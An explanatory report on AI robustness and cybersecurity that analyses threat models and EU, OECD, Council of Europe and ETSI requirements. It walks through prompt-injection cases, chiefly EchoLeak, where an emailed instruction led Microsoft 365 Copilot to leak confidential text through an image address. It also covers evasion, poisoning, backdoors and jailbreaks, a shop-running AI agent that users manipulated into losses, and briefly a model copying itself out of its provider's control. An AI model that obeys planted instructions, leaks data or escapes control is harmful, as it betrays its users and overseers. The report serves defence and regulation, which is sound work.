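# Robustness and safety requirements for AI systems under digital attack, and what a safety guarantee can promise

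## What do robustness, security and safety mean for an AI system?

AI systems can fail by accident or because someone attacks them. Research on deliberately caused failures goes back to at least 1988. In 2004 researchers showed that a sender could alter a message to get it past a spam filter trained on examples. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to mislead neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most modern AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces this history. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires "robustness and cybersecurity" of AI in fields such as medicine, hiring and policing. Engineers, security specialists and lawyers use these words differently, so the definitions come first.

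### The model and the system around it

An AI model is a trained mathematical function that takes an input, such as an image or text, and returns a label, a score or more text. An AI system is the model together with its software, data, permissions and users. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) list among a system's parts user interfaces, sensors, databases, network connections, and the steps that prepare inputs and process outputs. They also note that the Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules for high-risk uses apply to whole systems, while machine-learning research mostly deals with models.

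Two examples will recur. The first is a classifier of chest scans. A hospital's scanner produces an image, software adjusts its size and contrast, and the model returns a score for a suspected tumour. Scans above a set score go to the top of a radiologist's list. The second is an office assistant built on a large language model, which produces text in response to text. The assistant reads its owner's email and files, answers questions about them and can send mail.

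Microsoft 365 Copilot is a similar assistant, and an attack on it shows why the system matters as much as the model. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the software retrieved that email alongside internal documents. The model followed the instructions and wrote confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's program then automatically tried to load the image, and the request carried the text out of the company without anyone having to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability before the disclosure and found no sign that criminals had used it.

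*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in attacks of this kind, every component can look legitimate by itself. The system receives an email, retrieves documents the user is allowed to see and contacts an address on the web, and the harm comes from combining these steps. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison named the three conditions for such an attack: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a channel for sending data out. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without the attacker's text there is no way in, and without the channel there is no way out. An engineer can therefore prevent this theft by changing permissions, even if the model remains just as easy to deceive.

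### Robust, secure, safe

Robustness means keeping a stated level of performance under a stated range of disturbances. Researchers call it adversarial robustness when an attacker chooses the disturbances. Security means protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity (it does what its owner intends) and availability against attacks. A system is safe for a given use if its risk to people is acceptably low, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm.

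A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A chest-scan classifier that answers "no tumour" to every image is robust in one sense, because no attacker can change its answer by tampering with pixels. It gets a perfect result on a common measure of robustness, which Nolte and colleagues describe as the gap between accuracy on undisturbed and on disturbed data, but it is unsafe because it would miss every tumour and let patients die. A good classifier on a closed network that no outsider can reach is secure, but it is not robust if its error rate climbs when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different. If an attacker knocks the classifier offline for a day, security has failed, but no patient comes to harm if radiologists can read all the scans themselves in time.

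The meaning of "robustness" varies between fields. NIST's taxonomy uses it for the ability to withstand attacks, whereas the AI Act, whose wording the next section examines, limits it to accidental causes of failure and treats deliberate ones as a matter of cybersecurity. In this report, "robustness" covers both, and "adversarial robustness" means robustness to deliberate attacks.

### Robustness of what, to what?

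A claim that an AI system is "robust" is incomplete unless it says what the system is robust to. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise definitions that leave this open. By their account, one European technical report on neural networks defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No classifier could meet that definition if it were read literally, because the circumstances would include a blank image. Tamponi and colleagues ask for two specifications, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and a threshold for tolerable deviation.

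The relation fits in one line. Let P be the system's performance on undisturbed inputs, P(d) its performance under a disturbance d, D the set of disturbances that count, and t the tolerance. The system is robust in this sense if

P − P(d) ≤ t for every d in D.

Change the measure behind P, the set D or the number t, and the same system may pass or fail.

Whether a system counts as robust can depend on the choice of P. A classifier that screens 1,000 patients, ten of whom have a tumour, might find all ten under normal conditions but only five under some disturbance, with no other new mistakes. Its accuracy, the share of correct answers, drops by half a percentage point, but its recall, the share of tumours it finds, drops from 100% to 50%. A vendor who reports accuracy and tolerates a drop of one percentage point can call the system robust, while a hospital that cares about recall would reject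 it. Other uses call for other measures. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that picks videos for children, where it is better to lose some harmless videos than to let a harmful one through.

For D, the same paper lists differences in scanner model, patient size and radiation dose among the variations that a medical system reading CT scans may have to handle. A deliberate pattern of faint pixel changes is another kind of disturbance, and a system's passing a test on those variations is no evidence that it can handle such a pattern. Not every system needs to handle both. According to the paper, protection against attackers is crucial for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

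The words "for every d" also reflect a choice to measure the worst-case drop rather than the average. When disturbances are accidental, engineers often settle for the average drop, weighting each disturbance by how often it occurs. The worst case matters under attack because the attacker can pick a different d for each scan.

### The families of attack

The current NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, separates predictive AI, which labels or scores things, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Four families of attack matter most for the two examples.

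In an evasion attack, an attacker changes the input to a trained model so that it gives the wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Many laboratory attacks calculate changes too small for a person to see, but real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector was uncertain about, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made with techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

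Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or a ready-made component so that the resulting model misbehaves. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter, which kept learning from new mail. Components are a risk because developers commonly build on models trained by others. Such a model can contain a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a particular trigger, and researchers have found backdoors that persist after the developer trains the model further.

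Some attacks extract confidential information from a model without changing its behaviour. A model usually fits the examples it was trained on more closely than new ones, so an attacker who measures how well it fits a given record can infer whether that record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, an attacker who infers that someone's record was included also learns that the person has the disease. Attackers can also build a working copy of the model by querying it, then study the copy for weaknesses.

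Prompt injection is specific to systems built on language models. These models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as text, so an attacker can place instructions in material that the model was only supposed to read. In the taxonomy's example, an incoming message induces a model inside an email program to forward certain emails to the attacker. The taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker is a third party. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, who is often trying to get past the developer's restrictions.

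### Writing down the attacker

No system withstands every conceivable opponent, so a claim about attacks needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change, and what resources the attacker has. The field has three standard settings for the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and see the answers, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Analysts assume a white-box attacker to test a system against the worst case, although such attackers may be rare in practice.

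The table gives a threat model for each example. The email assistant's threat model adapts what Reddy and Gujral set out for EchoLeak and adds a budget. The threat model for the chest scans is an illustration that assumes a dishonest insider with access to the hospital's image archive.

| | Chest-scan classifier | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | The classifier to miss a tumour | Confidential text from the owner's mail and files |
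| Knows | The type of model and the public data behind it, but not its internal numbers | How the product works in general, including its known filters |
| Can change | The pixels of a stored scan, by amounts a radiologist would not notice | The wording of emails to the owner |
| Can spend | 1,000 trial queries | Some weeks of work and a private copy of the product to practise on |
| Cannot do | Retrain the model, or swap in another patient's scan | Log in as an employee, or put questions to the assistant directly |

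The bottom row deserves the most suspicion, because an insider who can edit a scan can perhaps also replace it with a healthy person's. Making the model more robust would not help then, since the classifier would correctly classify the image it was given. The hospital needs other defences against that threat, such as access controls on the archive. The email threat model also assumes that the victim sometimes uses the assistant, because the attack cannot work otherwise. This is a safe assumption when the victim's employer pays for the assistant.

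People who agree on how to describe an attack can still disagree about how bad it is. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 on the usual ten-point severity scale, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5.

### Why an attacker is different from bad luck

Suppose that one in a million faint alterations of a scan makes the classifier miss the tumour. Random noise in the scanner would produce such an alteration about once in a million tries, and the hospital might never see it happen, but an attacker would search for one deliberately. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate which small change to the pixels lowers the tumour score fastest, make that change, and repeat until the classifier misses the tumour. Without that knowledge, an attacker can submit altered scans and observe how the answers change. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods for doing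 this typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

The attacker may not need to query the hospital's system while searching for an input that fools it. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input which fools one model also fools another with the same task. The attacker can therefore train a substitute model, search on it for as long as necessary, and submit only the finished input to the hospital, whose logs would then show one scan and one wrong answer. For this reason, a low failure rate under random disturbances is weak evidence of how the system will perform under attack.

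Attackers also respond to repairs, unlike accidental changes such as a new X-ray machine. The flaws found in Microsoft 365 Copilot after EchoLeak show roughly how quickly new attacks can follow, although security researchers found and reported these ones. SearchLeak, disclosed in June 2026, needed one click on a link hosted on a Microsoft domain (ThaiCERT, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three more ways to steal data from Copilot by email which, like EchoLeak, needed no click. Microsoft has patched all three, and Simonovich's employer, the security company Cato Networks, knows of no affected customers (Faisal, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, 2026). Each repair dealt with the known routes but did not establish whether others existed.

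### What a guarantee has to state

A guarantee is a claim that a property holds under stated assumptions. It can rest on a mathematical proof, a statistical estimate or a legal promise to pay. Asking the same five questions about each guarantee helps to compare these different kinds. The following sections use these questions, though no law or standard prescribes them.

1. What is the property? This includes the measure of performance and the tolerance.
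2. What is the threat model, including the things the attacker supposedly cannot do?
3. Which version of the system does the claim cover, and where does that system end? Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025. Customers did nothing, and from then on they were using a different system.
4. What kind of evidence is there, and how much confidence does it justify? Most defences in use rest on the observation that they have worked so far, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.
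5. What follows if the claim turns out to be false? Somebody has to notice, something has to take over the work, and somebody may have to pay.

A vendor whose brochure calls a chest-scan classifier "robust against adversarial attack" answers none of these questions. A fuller claim might be that, for each of 1,000 stored test scans, changing the brightness of any pixels by up to 1% does not alter the answer of version 4.2 of the model, whatever the attacker knows. The vendor would support this with a mathematical proof for each scan. If anyone found a counterexample, the vendor would withdraw the version within a day, and radiologists would work without it in the meantime. A hospital could check this claim and hold the vendor to it. It could also see that the claim does not cover the scanner, the archive, the radiologist's list or any new scan.

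## What do laws, standards and international principles require?

Several texts call for AI systems to withstand attack, but their legal force varies widely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has issued a non-binding recommendation. The Council of Europe has drafted a treaty, the standards body ETSI has published a technical standard, and the European Union has passed a law with fines. None of these texts gives a number for how much resistance is enough.

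### Principles addressed to governments

The least binding text is Principle 1.4 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It states that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" throughout their lifecycle. They should work appropriately and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risk in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or "other adverse conditions". Governments that adhere to the recommendation undertake to promote and implement the principle, and the OECD calls on everyone who builds, deploys or runs AI systems to do the same.

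The recommendation does not define "adverse conditions", but the OECD's explanatory page *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* describes robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome them, "including digital security risks", so attacks count. The page refers to existing law, such as consumer protection, for the meaning of "unreasonable", and leaves governments to work out how far that law applies to AI. A hospital would therefore have to check its own country's law to find out whether its chest-scan classifier poses an unreasonable risk.

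In 2024 the OECD revised Principle 1.4 to add a call for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This may be the most practical part for a hospital under attack, which needs to be able to switch off the classifier and let radiologists read the scans unaided.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 12 requires each state to take measures, as appropriate, to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs, which could include requirements on quality and security (Council of Europe, 2024). This is weaker than Article 9, which requires states to adopt or maintain measures to "ensure" accountability. A state could arguably satisfy Article 12 by funding research on testing, without imposing any obligations on companies.

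The convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The convention would therefore cover a public hospital's classifier, but the state would decide whether the principles apply to a private clinic's. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the drafters kept the principles general so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances change.

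Twenty states and the EU have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but by October 2026 only the EU had ratified it and no date of entry into force was listed, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government database Overheid.nl. The EU declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, so for a company selling in the EU, the convention adds little to what the Act already requires.

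### A standard for those who build and run AI

In December 2025 the European standards organisation ETSI published EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. It sets out thirteen principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, and divides them into numbered provisions. Provisions that use "shall" are requirements, and those that use "should" are recommendations. Organisations follow the standard voluntarily, although a customer can make it binding on a supplier by contract.

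Most provisions apply to Developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and to System Operators, who build it into an organisation's infrastructure or maintain it there. The company selling the chest-scan classifier is a Developer and the hospital is a System Operator. If the hospital retrains the classifier on its own scans, it also becomes a Developer.

The most sweeping provision, 5.1.2-2, requires Developers and System Operators to design and implement their systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". It sets no threshold, lists no attacks and puts no limit on the attacker's resources, so no real system could comply with a literal reading. Other provisions soften the requirement. System Operators choose their controls in view of several considerations, including cost and their "corporate risk tolerance" (5.1.3-1.3), and "a higher level of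 risk will remain" in AI systems even after they have applied those controls (5.1.3-4). In effect, an organisation must withstand the attacks it considers worth the cost of withstanding. Companies commonly manage risk this way, but their tolerance tends to reflect their own potential losses, which are far smaller than those of a patient whose tumour goes unnoticed.

The narrower provisions are easier to check. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function (5.1.2-6). An email assistant that only summarises messages, for instance, should not have permission to send any. This removes one way of getting data out, though EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's assistant, did it by loading an image instead. Developers who let outside customers query a model must apply controls against attacks made through those queries, such as a limit on how often customers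 can send them (5.2.2-2). If Developers find a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell System Operators, who must tell users (5.1.3-2).

Developers must also test every system for security before release (5.2.5-1). The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them, and it does not specify what result counts as a pass.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act binds providers, the companies that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a regulated product that an outside body must assess before sale, such as a medical device. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls in a listed area, such as education, employment or law enforcement, and poses a significant risk. The chest-scan classifier would normally fall in the first group. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December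 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, available from the European Commission, sets three requirements for high-risk systems: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system must reach an "appropriate level" of each and maintain it "consistently" over its whole "lifecycle". Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Article 15(5) requires them to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, output or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

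Nolte and colleagues match Article 15(4) to robustness against chance errors and changed conditions, and Article 15(5) to adversarial robustness. For example, Article 15(4) applies if the classifier's error rate climbs because the hospital has bought a new X-ray machine, while Article 15(5) applies if an insider alters the pixels of a stored scan. An expert group's 2019 guidelines and a 2020 Commission white paper treated resistance to attack as part of robustness, but the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the Act. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) still uses the older meaning of robustness. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, by contrast, treats accidental threats as part of cybersecurity too.

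Dividing the duties by cause is hard to apply in practice. When a classifier misses a tumour on a scan with an odd pattern of pixels, the hospital may not know whether a faulty scanner caused the pattern or a person added it. It then cannot tell which paragraph covers the failure, although the two paragraphs set different levels of duty.

#### How resilient is resilient enough?

Nolte and colleagues note that the wording for accidents is "as resilient as possible", while the wording for attacks is just "resilient". They read the first as stricter, so that providers owe more protection against accidents than against attacks. They suggest the reason is that a provider can do more about faults in its own system than about what attackers do. This explains the wording but is only partly convincing. Accidents can also have causes outside a provider's control, such as which X-ray machine a hospital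 buys, and an attacker who searches for the worst input can do more harm with a given weakness than an accident would.

Other articles help clarify what is "appropriate". Under Article 8, providers must take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 allows some risk to remain after all measures are taken, provided it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues infer that the Act does not require complete protection, because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to defences. They also infer that providers must keep reviewing what level of protection is appropriate as technology changes.

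A provider can use state-of-the-art defences and still leave an unacceptable risk. For example, when an assistant ranks job applicants by reading their CVs, an applicant can attack it by hiding instructions in the text. If the best available defences still let one such attack in twenty succeed, a provider that uses them has kept up with the state of the art, but the remaining risk may be too high for decisions about people's jobs. In that case, the provider does not meet Article 9, which separately requires the remaining risk to be acceptable.

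#### Terms without a definition

The Act does not define "consistently". Nolte and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers often measure stability by variance, which is how much a score deviates from its average over time. Low variance alone would be a poor test, because it would favour a classifier that finds 80% of tumours every month over one that alternates between 85% and 95%, even though the second does better every month. Some variation is unavoidable, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable for each use.

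"Lifecycle" is also unclear. It might mean the period in which people use the system, or the whole span from first design to final shutdown. The Act uses "lifetime" elsewhere, and it is uncertain whether lawmakers meant something different by it. Since the Act mostly exempts systems still in development, Nolte and colleagues suggest that "lifecycle" may be there to make providers consider robustness while they design a system, not only when it is ready for sale.

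Providers also choose their own measure of accuracy, and Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", which means choosing whichever measure makes the system look best, as accuracy did in the earlier screening example. They ask for technical standards and Commission guidelines to close such gaps. Their paper interprets the law and was written before its high-risk duties applied, and they say they had no data on how providers cope with the law in practice.

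To identify "AI specific vulnerabilities", another undefined term, they propose testing whether a weakness disappears when ordinary rule-based software replaces the AI model. In EchoLeak, a plain keyword search would have ignored the attacker's instructions, so the language model's weakness to them counts as AI specific. The automatic loading of images, which the attack also needed, would have remained and is an ordinary software weakness. A provider who protected only the model would be reading Article 15 too narrowly, because the general duty in paragraph 5 covers all "system vulnerabilities". Nolte and colleagues likewise conclude that providers must assess a system's components individually and then combine the results.

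### Article 55 and the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Providers of these models must test them with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure behind it. Theft is a central concern because anyone who obtains a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the provider's safeguards. A voluntary code of practice describes measures such as encryption, access controls and protection against dishonest staff. Gardhouse and colleagues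 explain that the code also covers the possibility that a model copies itself out of the provider's control.

The cybersecurity duty covers stealing a model more clearly than deceiving one. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss the duty mainly as protection against theft and unauthorised access. Nolte and colleagues read it more broadly, because an accompanying recital mentions the "circumvention of safety measures", which would include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties by themselves. The separate duty to reduce systemic risks may still cover jailbreaks that could enable large-scale harm.

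Nolte and colleagues also found no duty in Article 55 to make these models robust against accidental problems such as noisy data. They present arguments for and against reading "adequate" protection as a lower standard than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. In English, "adequate" suggests a minimum, but the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use a single word for both terms.

The table compares the five sets of duties.

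| Text | Who must act | To what level | Against whom or what | Who judges | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principle 1.4 | Adhering governments; those who build or run AI | No "unreasonable" risk | Foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions" | Each government; the OECD reviews progress | None |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 12 | States that ratify | Measures "as appropriate" | No attacker specified | National oversight bodies and a joint follow-up mechanism | Left to national law |
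| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and System Operators who adopt it | "Withstand", with no threshold | Adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs, system failure | The organisation itself, or an assessor it chooses | None, unless a contract adds one |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Appropriate"; "as resilient as possible" for chance errors | Errors and faults; "unauthorised third parties" | The provider or an outside body before sale, public authorities afterwards | Fines |
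| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Adequate" cybersecurity | Theft and attacks on the model; systemic risks | The EU's AI Office | Fines |

### Does an authorised user count as an attacker?

Article 15(5) concerns "unauthorised third parties". The sender of the EchoLeak email was plainly one, but many attackers have permission to use the system they attack. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. The system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The users it was supposed to serve found it easy to manipulate. The shop was not a high-risk system, but the same could happen to one.

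On a narrow reading, Article 15(5) does not cover such people, because an employee with a valid login is not unauthorised and it would be odd to call an employee of the organisation using the system a third party. Yet Gardhouse and colleagues take the article to cover deliberate attempts by "users or third parties" to get around a system's safeguards, and Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks under cybersecurity, though neither paper argues the point at length.

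The broader reading has some support in the text. Permission usually covers particular actions, so a hospital employee who may view the scan archive is still unauthorised when altering a scan. Article 15(5) also lists inputs designed to cause a mistake among the attacks, without limiting who submits them. But the words "third parties" remain an obstacle, and a provider facing a fine would certainly cite them.

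Article 9 reduces the stakes because it requires providers to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", whoever the user is, and a chatbot provider can hardly claim that jailbreaks are unforeseeable. But Article 9 requires providers to manage risks, whereas Article 15(5) requires the system to be resilient. After an incident, a provider with good risk-management records would be better off if only Article 9 applied.

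The non-binding texts do not have this problem. OECD Principle 1.4 covers foreseeable misuse by anyone, and ETSI recommends that Developers check whether a model's outputs give System Operators or users "unintended influence over the system" (5.2.5-4.1).

### What do the rules mean for agents?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal with little human supervision. The email assistant becomes an agent when it answers messages and arranges meetings by itself. Whether Article 15 applies depends on its intended use. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

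An employer that turns an assistant sold for office correspondence into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must itself comply with Article 15. The original provider must help by sharing documentation and known weaknesses, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses.

If the assistant is not high-risk, an attack like EchoLeak can fall outside both of the Act's sets of rules. Article 15 does not apply, and the theft of one company's emails is hardly a systemic risk under Article 55, although a weakness that exposed thousands of companies at once might be. The EU's data-protection law still requires technical and organisational security measures, as Nolte and colleagues mention.

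Even where Article 15 applies, Gardhouse and colleagues find it a poor fit for agents. Accuracy presupposes a correct answer, and there may be none when an agent divides scarce housing assistance among applicants. Robustness fits better, but the Act's examples of how to achieve it are backup and fail-safe plans. These help when a server breaks down, but a backup model does not protect against prompt injection if it reads the same malicious email and follows the same instructions.

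They also criticise the list of attacks in Article 15(5), which focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, whereas an attacker may lead an agent through a series of steps that each look harmless. The criticism of the list is fair, but the list is not exhaustive, and the general duty of resilience is broad enough to cover such an attack. The bigger problem is that providers get no indication of what resilience to this kind of attack would involve.

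The Act also requires relatively little of the organisation that uses the agent, though that organisation often decides which mailboxes the agent can read and which tools it can operate. Organisations using high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. ETSI's voluntary standard gives more useful guidance here than the binding Act, because its rule on permissions applies to System Operators as well as Developers and deals directly with what makes email assistants dangerous.

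### Is vague wording a fault?

There are good arguments for open wording. One fixed threshold could not suit both a chest-scan classifier and an email assistant, since a limit on pixel changes does not apply to text. Attack methods also change faster than legislators can amend laws. A 2019 law listing known attacks would probably have left out prompt injection, but the OECD's phrase "adverse conditions", from the same year, covers it. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the 2024 revision, adds a diplomatic reason: countries with different legal systems can adapt non-binding principles at their own pace, and 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the OECD's principles by then.

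The same freedom lets countries adopt different rules. *AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco, 2024) compared how national rules implement Principle 1.4 and found a "patchwork". Even countries that imposed the same kind of requirement, such as testing, differed in the details. A provider selling in several countries therefore cannot infer from the shared principle what any one country will require.

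Within a single country, vague wording makes it hard for a provider to know when it has done enough. Two vendors could sell chest-scan classifiers that differ greatly in robustness, and both could call their level "appropriate". The careful vendor would have higher costs and no easy way to show customers what they get in return. Before acting against the careless vendor, an authority would have to establish what "appropriate" requires.

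Lawmakers can compensate by prescribing procedures, and the AI Act does this extensively. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 87 duties, which four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified. Only a minority directly addressed sources of risk specific to AI. Most required providers to set up processes or produce documents, such as instructions for use that state the provider's contact details. Such duties are clear and easy to check, and good records help investigators after an attack, but a provider can fulfil all of them and still sell a system that is easy to fool.

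Vague wording can also hide that nobody knows how to measure a property. A law can set a speed limit as a number because speedometers exist. The AI Act leaves the measurement of resistance to attack to future work. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but it doesn't name cybersecurity, which is where the Act puts resistance to attack.

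A law can require providers to disclose what they are claiming without setting a threshold, and the AI Act partly does this. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A hospital could therefore read what level the vendor claims for its classifier. To judge that claim, it would also need the vendor's threat model, including how many queries the assumed attacker can make and which pixels they can change.

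## How is compliance with these requirements checked?

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, a provider has to show that the system complies with the AI Act, including the requirement in Article 15 to resist attacks. The article contains no tests or thresholds, so the EU relies on technical standards to supply them. Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards organisations, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

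### From Article 15 to the CE mark

The process starts when the Commission requests a standard. For the AI Act, it sent a request in 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, and amended it in 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Seven Commission officials may attend its meetings as observers. They advise on the law but do not vote or write the text.

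The Commission then reviews the finished standard. According to its checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence. When the Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

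If a standard passes the review, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Article 40 of the AI Act then gives providers who follow this harmonised standard a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that their systems meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Providers may choose other methods, but then they have to argue that their level of protection is "appropriate". As of February 2026, the Commission had not cited any standards for the AI Act, so none gave providers this presumption.

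The next step is the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows before sale that a system meets the legal requirements. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, so the mark is the provider's own statement that the system complies, even when an outside body has examined it. A provider that later makes a substantial modification needs a new assessment.

A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. This rule comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, repeats it. The rule could help the provider of a program that ranks job applicants,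 but not the vendor of the chest-scan classifier, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

### Which systems need an outside body?

For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring and education, the provider assesses compliance itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or infer their emotions, may need assessment by a notified body. This is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. A biometric provider can still assess its own system if it fully applies harmonised standards.

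AI in a regulated product follows the compliance procedure for that product. The chest-scan classifier would normally go to a notified body under medical-device law, and that body would also check it against Article 15. Some other product laws let manufacturers assess their own products, without an outside examination before sale, if they follow harmonised standards. The European Union has confirmed that manufacturers keep this option when they add AI, but they must then also apply harmonised standards, or specifications written by the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

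Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body may ask for further evidence or tests, and it must run tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters only if other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. This limit sensibly protects trade secrets, but it makes white-box attacks harder to include in a routine assessment.

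The body also needs the right expertise. Under the 2026 amendments, authorities approve bodies for particular types of AI, with separate codes for systems that process images, for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as agents. For a transitional period, bodies already approved under product laws such as the medical-device rules can assess high-risk AI if authorities have checked that they meet certain requirements. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

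*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act into concrete checks, divided into controls (of processes and safeguards) and tests (of how the system behaves). Under "robustness to attacks" it lists only one check, whether the provider carries out red teaming, meaning simulated attacks. Taken literally, this check requires only that the exercise took place, so a system could pass after failing every simulated attack. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive, and a competent assessor would ask for the results, but would still need a rule for deciding which results are good enough.

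### The draft standard on resisting attacks

That rule is supposed to come from prEN 18282, a draft published as CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems and supports Article 15(5), the paragraph on attacks. CEN and CENELEC opened it for comments on 7 May 2026 and planned to publish it on 12 January 2027. The published standard would create a presumption of conformity only after the Commission had reviewed and cited it.

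The draft's introduction, scope, table of contents and many of its definitions are free to read, but the full text must be bought. The headings go step by step from the system's surroundings to the evidence. Clause 5 sets up the overall framework. The table lists the clauses after it, with illustrative questions about the chest-scan classifier that are not from the draft.

| Clause | Subject | Illustrative question for the chest-scan classifier |
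|---|---|---|
| 6. Circumstances | Operational context, assets to protect, conditions of use | Who can edit scans in the hospital's archive? |
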